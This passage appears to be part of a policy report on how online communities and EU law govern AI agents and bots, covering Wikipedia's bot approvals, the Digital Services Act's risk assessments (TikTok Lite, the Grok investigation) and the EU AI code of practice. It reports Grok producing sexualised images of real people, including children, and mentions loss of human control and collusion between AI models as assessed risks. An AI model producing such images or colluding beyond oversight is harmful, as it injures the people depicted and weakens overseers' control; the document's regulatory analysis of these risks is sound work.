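For many years, English Wikipedia's community has controlled which bots may edit its articles. Under the site's bot policy, a bot's operator has to file a public request describing what the bot will do and how often it will edit. The operator has to show that the bot is harmless and useful, and that the community agrees the task is worth doing. Any editor can comment. Experienced volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group then usually authorise a trial with a fixed limit, such as 50 edits or seven days. When the trial ends, the operator posts the results, people review the edits, and the group approves the bot, asks for another trial or turns it down. Approval covers only the task in the request, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions.

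Several features of this approval process would suit AI agents: the operator bears the burden of proof, the trial comes before general use, and community members decide. Limiting approval to one task would also help a forum whose welcoming agent starts answering technical questions after an update.

The trials are much weaker as tests of group effects. Reviewing 50 edits is close to an isolated test, because people check whether each edit is correct. It can't show whether newcomers will still be editing in six months. Each bot in a series could also pass while the site became less welcoming, as some researchers think happened when Wikipedia's newcomer retention fell. For bots that deal with people, communities could add a longer trial with a margin to the current procedure, but this would take more volunteer time, which is already scarce.

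### The Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives very large platforms the first responsibility for assessing the "systemic risks" of their services. Article 34 requires them to do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The duty applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated.

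The adopted text published by the Council of the EU lists four kinds of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to health, minors and well-being, including gender-based violence. Platforms must also consider how automated exploitation of their service affects these risks. Damage to civic discourse is clearly a group-level effect. An agent that divided a country's political forums might well count, but one that made a single gardening forum go quiet almost certainly wouldn't.

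Article 34 of the Act leaves the choice of method, comparison group and margin to the platform, which doesn't need anybody's permission to launch. Independent auditors check compliance once a year, and the platform has up to three months after receiving their report to publish its risk assessment. It can leave out any parts it considers confidential. Outsiders may therefore not read about a feature's risks until long after its launch.

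Scholars disagree about whether this is a good model. Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, sees the assessments as a critical step towards holding platforms accountable, because they address harms to society. Griffin (2024), in *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?*, objects that deciding what counts as a risk is a political choice, and that leaving it to technical experts strengthens companies and states. The platforms' reports so far give Griffin some support. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* examined the second set, published in November 2025, and found that they still treated risks to civic discourse mainly as the work of "bad actors". That description would not cover the risk that people stop talking to each other because an agent answers all their questions.

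TikTok Lite was an early test of the duty to assess risks before launch. In April 2024, TikTok introduced a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. The European Commission was concerned about addiction, particularly among children (Irish Legal News, *TikTok to withdraw reward programme opposed by EU*). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*, the company had not done the required assessment before the launch. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened emergency measures, and TikTok suspended the rewards within two days. On 5 August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw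 TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). The Commission could act on the missing assessment without proving that the rewards were addictive, which makes the duty useful for slow harms that may take years to prove.

The case of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, has gone much more slowly. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether X submitted a report on Grok before deploying it. Vergnolle found that none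 of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and argues that a platform shouldn't be able to leave a built-in service out of its reports.

On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still described the investigation as under way. The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, as updated on 24 July, shows no findings on Grok. It shows that the Commission accepted an action plan from X that month, but *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reports that the plan followed a fine. The list dates that €120 million fine to December 2025, before the Grok investigation began.

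Neither case is mainly about group effects. Testing Grok in isolation would have caught its images, since each one is harmful by itself, and the Commission's main worry about TikTok Lite was its effect on individual users. Another part of the X investigation is closer to a group effect. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports that the investigation also covers X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok, which helps decide what everybody on the platform sees.

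The Act will soon reach more of the places where agents meet communities. In August 2026 the European Commission designated Reddit as a very large platform and ChatGPT as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). They have until January 2027 to comply. A gardening community on Reddit will then be part of a service that has to assess its risks, unlike a forum with its own small website.

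### The EU's code of practice

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They must define in advance how much risk is acceptable and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. This resembles a margin, although the code's limits mostly describe what a model can do rather than how it affects the people around it.

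Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four to a group effect, because it includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations. But a developer could assess it by testing how persuasive the model is in single conversations, which would miss anything members pass on to each other. The code also mentions collusion between AI models as a source of risk, and it accepts simulations as a way to evaluate a model.

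The code doesn't call for comparing communities with and without an agent, or for measuring norm drift, segregation or newcomer retention. A developer could decide that such effects are a risk to society and test for them, but another could sign the code and follow it carefully without ever reaching that conclusion. A small company that builds an agent to welcome newcomers, using somebody else's model, would usually fall outside the safety chapter.
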